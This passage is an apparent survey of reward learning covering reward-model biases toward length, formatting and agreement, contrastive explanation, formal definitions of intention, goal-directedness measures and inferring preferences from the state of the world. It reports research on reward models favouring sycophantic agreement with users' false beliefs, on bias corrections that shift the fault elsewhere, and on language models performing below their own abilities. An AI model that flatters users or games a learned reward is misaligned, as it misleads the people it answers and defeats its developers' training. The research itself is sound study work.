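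Tien and colleagues also added noise to the labels. In one version, a simulated person followed the Boltzmann choice rule and mislabelled about 3 percent of pairs. The resulting policies were far worse, although the reward models were at least as accurate on new pairs as those trained on perfect labels. More data seemed to make the policies worse still, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. This is surprising because the Bradley–Terry model assumes this kind of noise, so a learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward should recover from it. Perhaps even 52,326 pairs were too narrow a sample, since they all came from 324 trajectories.

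### Length, formatting and agreement in language model rewards

The most direct way to test a reward model for bias is to change one feature of a response and see whether the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for length in *One Bias After Another*, using school maths problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. All five reward models they tested were biased, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordier. Several newer models became less likely to pick the correct answer when it was wordier. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

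Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every training pair in which a response contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in one of these formats, with the formatted response marked as chosen. They tested each reward model on pairs of responses that were identical except for the format.

| Share of added pairs | Formatted response wins, bold text | Formatted response wins, lists |
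|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition was no more than about 500 pairs. Such a small number can have this effect because no other pair contained evidence about the format. Removing all the pairs that differ in a feature therefore makes it easy for a few pairs to bias the reward model on that feature.

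*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the relevant evidence about agreement with the user comes only from mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favours agreement on average if the agreeing response's log odds of winning, averaged across these pairs, are positive. Winning most comparisons isn't enough. If agreeing responses win 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs but only 1 percent of the time in the rest, the average is slightly negative.

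Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of questions. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on these questions and less on the others. Fein and colleagues found that reward models that could identify the right answer unaided still favored a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time.

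Because surface features are correlated, penalising one can shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can look the same whether a correction removed a bias or moved it. The difference shows up only in responses from a model trained on the corrected reward.

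### Biases of the judges and biases of the pairs

A reward model may score long answers higher because the judges prefer them, or because the judges saw few good short ones. Asking judges to compare responses that differ only in length helps to tell these two explanations apart.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (0.36). The reward models and the people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists. The judges therefore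 seem to share the reward models' preference for lists but not their preference for jargon.

In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. That is a weak association for such a strong bias, so the pairs probably don't fully explain it. The comparison with people is also imperfect because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, exaggerating a feature makes it easier to notice, and people may then object to jargon they would otherwise overlook.

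Some judges have biases of their own. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs that differed only in format, it picked the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the one with emojis 87 percent. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred responses were longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Choosing better pairs can't remove this kind of bias, because a reward that accurately reproduces the judgements will reproduce the bias too.

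Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias toward agreement may depend on who judges the answers. People who rate answers to their own questions may share a mistake in the question and so prefer the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues expect independent judges to produce less sycophantic rewards, but they haven't tested this.

### When more data helps

An error is systematic if collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't shrink it. A strong correlation between features doesn't by itself cause a systematic error. If the learner can observe both correctness and length, and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model without caring about length, the estimated weight on length still approaches zero as the data grow, though more slowly than it would without the correlation.

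| Pairs in which the correct answer is longer | Pairs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 90% | About 2,800 |
| 99% | About 25,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The numbers come from the usual formula for two correlated features, which multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. In the 90 percent case ρ is 0.8.

More data can't correct the error if the two features always vary together, if the judges themselves are biased, or if the learner can't observe what the judges care about. It also can't help a reward model that can't represent the right reward, or whose training never finds it. In the scratching task, the reward model's inputs were enough to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch, but more data and a larger network didn't help. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated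 whether a scratch had occurred.

When the comparison pairs don't determine the reward, a text reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then compared how the reward models scored possible answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already differed in the same way.

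The Llama and Gemma versions became close only after about 100,000 pairs. A reward model that started from Qwen still differed from both at that point. So more data can weaken what a reward model inherits from its starting model, but the amount needed depends on the models and probably on how often the pairs involve the values in question. The starting model may also explain why Zhang and colleagues still found a mild preference for bold text after removing every pair that contained it.

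### Useful rewards from flawed pairs

Many imperfect datasets still produce useful reward models. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of each model's internal representation that tracked length, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, so these models weren't relying on length for most of their accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that on one ethics task every model it analysed favoured the longer option, yet accuracy at equal length stayed within 3 percentage points of the original figure.

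Length can also be a sign of quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested a simple remedy that gave less weight to pairs in which the chosen response was longer. Accuracy improved on hard cases but fell on easy ones and on other kinds of data.

A simple goal is easier to recover. In one of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a simulated animal had to run, and the true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. When trained on 780 pairs, the reward model still scored a poor policy above a good one, but with 52,326 pairs it scored the good one far higher.

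How much a wrong weight matters also depends on how the developer uses the reward. If the correct answer is longer in 90 percent of pairs, a reward based on length will still rank about 90 percent of new pairs from the same source correctly. The reward becomes dangerous when the developer trains a language model to maximize it, because adding words is much easier than getting more answers right.

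## How "why this rather than that?" selects a reason for action

When the better answer in a pair is also longer, a developer could ask the judge which difference mattered. But the reason the judge gives also depends on the alternatives, because people usually explain a choice by comparing it with something else.

The standard example in philosophy is the American bank robber Willie Sutton. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells Alan Garfinkel's 1981 version. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

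The alternative Q in "why P rather than Q?" is called the foil. Suppose robbing a bank brings in 3 units of money and 1 of excitement, robbing a shop brings in 1 of each, and an honest job brings in 3 of money and no excitement. The bank differs from the shop only in money and from the job only in excitement, so the foil determines which of the two explains Sutton's choice of the bank. Likewise, a learner with a linear reward would raise only its weight on money after seeing him pick the bank over the shop, and only its weight on excitement after seeing him pick the bank over the job.

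Sutton probably never gave the famous answer. Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* calls it "the quote that never was", and Sutton denied saying it in his memoir. He wrote there that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it, which would have answered the priest's question. Money would have been a poor answer, since Sutton stole about $2 million but spent more of his adult life in prison than out of it.

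### Contrast classes

In 1972, Fred Dretske drew philosophers' attention to contrastive statements. Sometimes a speaker indicates the contrast just by stressing a word. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis imagines someone asking why he *flew* to Brisbane. Lewis would answer that he had too little time to go by train. He wouldn't give his reasons for visiting Brisbane, because they would have applied however he travelled.

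Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, turned this observation into a theory of why-questions. In his account a why-question has three parts:

- the topic, which is the fact to be explained;
- the contrast class, which is the comparison set for the question and contains the topic and its alternatives;
- the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants.

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can have several contrast classes. If the alternatives are other fruits, "because he was hungry" is a bad answer, since a pear would also have fed him. It is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve. The wording doesn't show which contrast the speaker means, so the listener has to infer it from context.

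The relevance relation matters when someone is looking for the goal behind an action. Van Fraassen imagines being asked why he got up at seven. If the questioner wants to know what led up to it, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If the questioner wants a motive, he may have none to give, because he got up only from habit and could easily have stayed in bed. Both questions have the same topic and contrast class, but only the second is about what he wanted.

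A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where X is the contrast class. It implies that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that A is true and relevant. What makes A a good reason is a separate question, and a hard one. Bengt Hansson proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. Van Fraassen objects that taking vitamin C would then explain recovery from a cold, because recovery is almost certain for people who take it, even though it may be just as certain for people who don't.

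### The difference condition

Under Lewis's more specific test, explaining why P happened rather than Q means giving information about the causes of P that wouldn't also have applied to Q. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would have applied equally to a trip to any of the others.

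In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks what would follow if Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of P (going to Monash) and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q (not going to Oxford). An Oxford invitation is a corresponding event, so the Monash invitation fails this condition when both universities invite him.

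The same fact can therefore explain P against one foil but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. If neighbouring countries had the same drought but no famine, something else, such as India's lack of food reserves, must explain why India had a famine and they did not.

When someone chooses deliberately, the cause is often something they believe about the chosen option. A judge's belief that answer A is correct explains why they chose it over B only if they didn't believe the same about B. This is similar to the rule for linear rewards, where a feature that both options share cancels out.

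Lipton acknowledges that his condition is incomplete. It gives no guidance when P and Q differ in several ways, as the two responses in a preference pair usually do. It also works best when both cases actually happened. For example, a thermometer's mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which the corresponding event was missing.

He also explains why people use foils. Asking why a car is belching black smoke invites a list of every cause of the smoke, including many that the engine needs to run. Asking why it is smoking rather than running normally points to the fault. A foil also holds constant everything the two cases share, even things the questioner doesn't know about. This helps anyone who builds preference pairs, because two responses that differ in one respect rule out all their shared features as reasons for the preference,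 without anyone having to list them.

### Objections to the theory

Some contrasts compare two separate histories, as in the question philosophers often discuss of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Both men could have contracted it, so the two outcomes don't exclude each other the way two destinations do. Lipton treats Jones as a stand-in for a Smith who stayed healthy. We can't observe that Smith, so we look at someone similar and ask what differed. This seems right, but the answer is then only as reliable as the match between the two people.

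Lewis argues that if a process is truly random, nothing explains why it produced one outcome rather than another, even if that outcome was much more probable, because everything leading up to it would have been the same either way. If the randomness in the Boltzmann choice rule is real, the difference in reward explains the odds, but not why the person chose one option rather than the other. If the choice only looks random because the observer can't see some of what the person sees, there is an explanation, but the observer doesn't know it.

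A why-question may also seem to have no foil. Paul Humphreys argued in 1989 that someone could ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. A defender of contrasts can reply that the foil is the flame's not being green. David-Hillel Ruben calls "why P rather than not P?" a tediously redundant way of asking "why P?". Gijsbers agrees that such a foil adds nothing to the question, since it excludes nothing. He argues that someone with no contrast in mind would be asking for everything that made a difference to the flame, and nobody could supply that.

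The most serious objection is that contrastive explanations can be reduced to ordinary ones. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not Q". On this view, explaining the contrast requires explaining both why P happened and why Q didn't, so it can never be easier than explaining P alone. Lipton gives a counterexample in which he went to see *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since he could have stayed at home.

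Gijsbers gives the example of somebody who is sticking a knife into their hand and explains this by saying that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why they prefer the knife to the fire, but not why they are using a knife on themselves. A learner that observed only this choice could infer that the knife has a higher reward than the fire, but not that the person likes it.

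Christopher Hitchcock offers a version of the reduction that these examples don't refute. On his view, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two happened. In the theatre example, that assumption rules out staying at home. The Boltzmann rule makes this idea exact. Once we know that someone chose one of two particular options from a larger set, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model for that pair. The other options cancel out, so the formula can't show why the person preferred the chosen option to any of them.

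Gijsbers concludes that the two sides have little left to disagree about, since a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, which would cover every possible foil and which nobody can give. Van Fraassen would resist the idea of a full explanation. He argues that even an omniscient being would have only information, which becomes an explanation when somebody with particular interests asks a question. On either view, an answer to one why-question reveals part of what a person wants, and the foil determines which part.

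### Explaining what an artificial agent is after

Tim Miller's 2019 survey made research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences widely known in AI. Miller argued that people who ask why a system did something usually want to know why it didn't do something else. Several methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents now compare the agent's action with an alternative.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), an agent learns which situations it expects to reach after each action, and how often. The method then subtracts the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best one. In blackjack, for example, a player whose cards add up to 10 can take another card or stick. The comparison shows that sticking is more likely to lead to a loss.

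If the reward is a sum over consequences, multiplying each difference between the two options' consequences by its reward shows how much that difference contributed to the decision. For example, a robot gets 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.5 for each step and 2 for each square of rug it crosses. It goes round the rug in 12 steps and scores 4 points.

| Foil | Foil's total | What going round changes | Effect on reward |
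|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three squares of rug in 8 steps | 0 | Avoids the rug, takes 4 more steps | +6 − 2 |
| Take a longer way round in 16 steps | 2 | Saves 4 steps | +2 |
| Stay put | 0 | Reaches the goal, takes 12 more steps | +10 − 6 |

The robot's behaviour and reward are the same in every row. Depending on the foil, the answer to "why this rather than that?" is that the robot wants to keep off the rug, save time or reach the goal.

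The same subtraction works for a learned reward, with two trajectories in place of two actions. For example, the simulated feeding robot's learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the person's mouth. Comparing a trajectory that stops in front of the mouth with one that reaches it would make that reward look sensible. To expose the error, a developer would have to compare the trajectory that reaches the mouth with one that ends behind the head.

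### Whether contrasts help people

It is harder to tell whether such explanations help people work out an agent's goal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested this fairly directly, by having participants view explanations of an agent's behaviour and then predict which of two reward components the agent prioritised. One method, COViz, showed the outcome of the agent's action alongside what would have happened if it had taken a different one. A second, reward decomposition, split the expected reward for each action into its components. A third combined the two.

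In the first study, each of 147 people saw only one type of explanation. In the second, 50 people saw a different type for each agent. Combining COViz with reward decomposition significantly improved people's predictions. This supports adding contrasts to information about the reward, but not relying on contrasts alone. Developers can't always supply information about the reward, since many rewards don't come in labelled components.

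In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared pairs of explanations and picked the one they found more helpful. They tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, perhaps because the example was so simple that the best action was already obvious. But people can find an explanation helpful and still be wrong about the agent.

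*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) tested how well people could predict an agent's behaviour. Participants read a summary of the agent's policy and chose its next move from five possibilities. A complete summary stated every move, while a contrastive one described only where the agent departed from another policy. Complete summaries generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and were no worse when they were longer. Readers of a contrastive summary have to consult a second policy, which may take more effort than the shorter text saves.

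Someone can also predict an agent's moves without knowing its goal, for example by learning that the robot always turns left at the rug. *RACCER* (2023) therefore tested prediction and understanding of goals separately. Its participants predicted the actions of two agents trained on different rewards and answered questions about what each agent preferred.

### When the system picks the wrong foil

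The blackjack method and some of the explanations that the 82 people compared used the agent's second-best option as the foil. This is convenient because the agent has already ranked its options, but the person asking may have a different alternative in mind.

The robot's second-best option is the longer way round, so an automatic explanation would be that its route saves four steps compared with that option. But its owner might have been wondering why it didn't go straight across the rug. The owner may then take the explanation, though true, to mean that crossing the rug would have been slower, when it would have been four steps quicker. The owner may also conclude that the robot's only goal is to save time, and expect it to cross the next rug that offers a short cut.

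Another reason the second-best option is often a poor comparison is that it tends to resemble the best one, so the two share most of their consequences, including the goal that matters most. In the example, both routes reach the goal, so the answer doesn't include it. An agent with many near-identical options could explain everything it does by tiny savings of time.

Hilton (1991) argues that an explanation makes sense only together with the question it answers. "Why did the US drop the atom bomb on Japan?" could mean "Why on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951?" The answer might then be that the US had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945, but that would be a strange reply to someone asking why it used the bomb at all. Lewis similarly points out that information can be true and detailed but address the wrong question. The priest could tell that Sutton had missed the point,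 but a less attentive listener would have concluded that Sutton chose crime over work for the money.

A system can reduce this risk by stating its foil. If it says "I went this way because it was four steps shorter than the other way round", the owner can easily see the mismatch and ask again. The system could also let people name the foil. The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* allows this in principle, because it can compare the learned policy with any other.

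But the person asking may name something that the agent couldn't have done. Sometimes the right response is what van Fraassen calls a correction, a reply that denies something the question takes for granted. The answer to "why the stairs rather than the lift?" may be only that the lift was broken, which fully explains the contrast without revealing a goal.

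## How counterfactual reference points fix what an agent is said to intend

Someone who asks "why this rather than that?" supplies the alternative. A formal definition of intention also needs an alternative to compare an action with, and the definition itself has to specify it. This alternative is usually counterfactual, either something the agent didn't do or a situation that didn't arise.

### If the outcome were certain anyway

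In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted had the outcome been certain anyway. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb also kills Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. Sibella's death is a side effect because he would plant the bomb even if she were certain to die without it.

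This simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead, because he would still plant the bomb if only one of the deaths were certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of outcomes. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a, given the agent's own beliefs, and REF(a) for the reference set, which contains the other actions to compare it with. An agent that does a intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set O for which

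EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as under a), where the maximum runs over every a′ in REF(a),

and no smaller set within O meets the same condition. Fixing O "as under a" gives each outcome in O the value it would have had if the agent had done a. The requirement about smaller sets keeps side effects out.

To intend a particular result, the agent must also think it possible and think no other possible result better. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death.

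What an agent is said to intend can change with the reference set. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. A second job pays the same but would please his parents instead. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, while working itself is worth −1. His job is worth 7 in total, the other job 6 and not working 0.

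| What is certain anyway | Value of not working | Value of the other job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The money | 5 | 6 |
| Impressing his girlfriend | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains only not working, that alternative reaches 7 only with both outcomes, so he intends to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the set contains only the other job, impressing his girlfriend is enough, so he intends only that. Although he values the money most, it cancels out because both jobs pay it, just as a shared feature cancels out when linear rewards are compared. He still doesn't intend to earn the money when the set contains both alternatives, because the other job reaches 9 once his girlfriend is impressed.

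### Testing intention through behaviour

Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to find inside a neural network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition for learned agents. It compares whole policies instead of single actions and allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others.

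Ward and colleagues illustrate their second change to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition with a recommender system that earns reward when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system, though the system can't cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended result to be the best possible one, so their definition counts the watching as intended only when the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues' version counts it as intended only when the system's choice of content affects whether the user keeps watching.

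Ward and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't use utilities. The tester makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have had that effect, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent acts optimally however the environment changes and switches from its original policy whenever another would do just as well.

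This test has no explicit reference set, but its result still depends on what else the agent could switch to. If someone promised the man that his girlfriend would be impressed anyway, he would switch to the other job. If someone promised him $1,000 anyway, he would stay where he is. So by this test, he doesn't intend to earn money, unless the tester also takes the other job away.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to published results on the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the end of the level. The agent still ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour, so it had intended to get the coin.

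They then tried the test on the language model GPT-4 by adding words to a prompt.

| Original prompt | What the added words made certain | Change in GPT-4's reply | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin, where before it told the user to call for help | It intended the user to get help |
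| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | None, it keeps hinting | It didn't intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses, where before it translated | It intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

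The last result looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised their purpose already, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added words did more than make an outcome certain. A fairer comparison would name C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user already knows how to make it.

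The table contains only single exchanges, so it shows how the test works but not how reliable it is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition of intention as still an open problem, and cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems, which calls trying to write one the road to hell.

### How much better than chance

A related line of work measures how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a given goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two predictions of the behaviour, one that assumes the agent pursues the goal and one that assumes it acts at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

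max over b of E[ log P_b(d) − log(1/n) ].

Here d is the action the agent takes, P_b(d) is its probability under the Boltzmann choice rule with rationality b, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. For several decisions, the total is the sum of the terms.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting b predicts that same rate, with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always avoids it, because a negative b predicts avoidance perfectly. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. They point out that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random, so that the random policy would also separate seeking the cheese from avoiding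 it.

The random baseline depends on how the analyst counts the options. Suppose the analyst splits "away from the cheese" into three directions, and the mouse takes each equally often. A random mouse would now find the cheese only a quarter of the time, so the score rises from 0.19 to 0.67, even though the mouse goes to the cheese as often as before. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that describing the decision in more detail can affect the score.

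The size of the goal matters too. In a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the best policy's score fell as the goal area grew. More policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When the algorithm could pick the utility function itself, the score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

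A low score can also mean that the agent wanted to do better but couldn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by adding another reference point:

goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R is the agent's average total reward, R_random is what random actions would earn, and R_capable is the most the agent could earn by using its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the best pair is 19 cm, and the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67 relative to its own ability and (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5 relative to the best pair.

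Everitt and colleagues estimated R_capable by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, they recorded a model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 performed below their own abilities. The models often took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

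*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese may wander like one that doesn't. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good for reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 when the agent can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every mouse then scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a mouse has no interest in cheese.

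They are right about that, but MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence and accept that an agent may have a goal without showing it. If there is no cheese to find, a mouse may still want cheese, but its behaviour can't show that. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. The same path through the maze fits a mouse that wants cheese, one that wants that particular piece and one that wants to stop being hungry, so no baseline for that maze can distinguish them.

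The best possible policy is also a common reference point, but comparing an agent with it can miss some of what attracts the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in small grids. One grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Comparing its moves with the optimal policy wouldn't reveal this attraction, because both paths are optimal. Its moves were optimal slightly more often with the key there (76.0 percent) than in an identical grid without it (74.3 percent).

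The identical grid without the key is the more useful comparison here. The model took considerably different routes in the two grids. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4 percent of runs against 75.5 percent), but with about 100 runs in each grid, that gap could be chance. In another grid with a useless key and no door, 75 percent of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key.

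Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activations and found a rough map of the grid. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is a mistake in the real grid may be sensible on the model's map, so a fair reference point may be the best policy given the agent's beliefs.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

A learner can use counterfactuals to infer a goal without seeing anyone act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Alice, its owner, told it where to go but forgot to mention the vase. She had been walking around the room before, yet the robot finds the vase intact. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

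Their method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), with the sum running over every trajectory τ that ends in s₀.

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, θ is the list of weights in Alice's reward, and p(τ | θ) comes from maximum causal entropy IRL. The learner looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, allowing for its prior over the weights.

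The intact vase is evidence of what Alice wants only because some trajectories would have broken it. Suppose Alice could have taken any of four equally short routes, three of which go through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives with probability one quarter. If she cares a great deal, it always survives, so finding it intact favours caring by 4 to 1. If none of the routes goes near the vase, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

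Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small grids. One robot followed its instructions literally. Another also avoided any change to the features of the room. The third avoided making unreachable any situations that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

| Task | Literal | Avoids any change | Compares with doing nothing | Infers from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
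| Avoid a vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being told to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that avoided any change broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that compared its actions with doing nothing treated using up a battery as damage, although Alice had evidently been using up batteries herself. Shah and colleagues' method handled both cases, but it failed when the vase was far from Alice's route, because none of her reasonable alternatives would have broken it.

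That failure depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. When it considered every starting point equally likely, some of the imagined routes went through the vase, so the robot learned to avoid it. Being less certain about Alice's past gave the robot a more useful set of alternatives.

The goal the robot infers also depends on how long it thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain what it sees. If it assumes far too many, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, but two apples in the basket become evidence that she hardly cares about apples, since she could have picked many more. The method wouldn't infer preferences that leave no such evidence. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it isn't there because of anything they did.

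The original method requires a known model of the environment and hand-written features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned components that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their algorithm reproduced particular skills in simulated physical environments, given a single state from someone performing the skill well.

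### Rewards the designer could have written

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply similar reasoning to a hand-written reward function in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows the reward as written may drive straight through lava.

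They treat the written reward, which they call the proxy, as a choice that Alice made because it produced good behaviour on her training maps. This makes writing a reward another case of reward-rational implicit choice. If the true reward has weights w, then after seeing the proxy the robot's belief is

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(b·w·f) / Σ exp(b·w·f′).

Here f is the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training maps, f′ is the same average for another proxy, and the sum runs over every proxy Alice could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the method assumes this set of proxies is known.

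The robot's inference from Alice's proxy depends on which other proxies she could have written. Suppose her proxy sends the robot round the grass, b is 1, and the robot is comparing two hypotheses: the detour is worth 2 more to her than the short cut, or both routes are worth the same to her. If she could have written only two proxies, one that produces the detour and one that produces the short cut, her choice favours the first hypothesis by 1.8 to 1. If nine of ten possible proxies produce the short cut, her choice favours it by 4.5 to 1. If all of them produce the detour, her choice doesn't favour either hypothesis.

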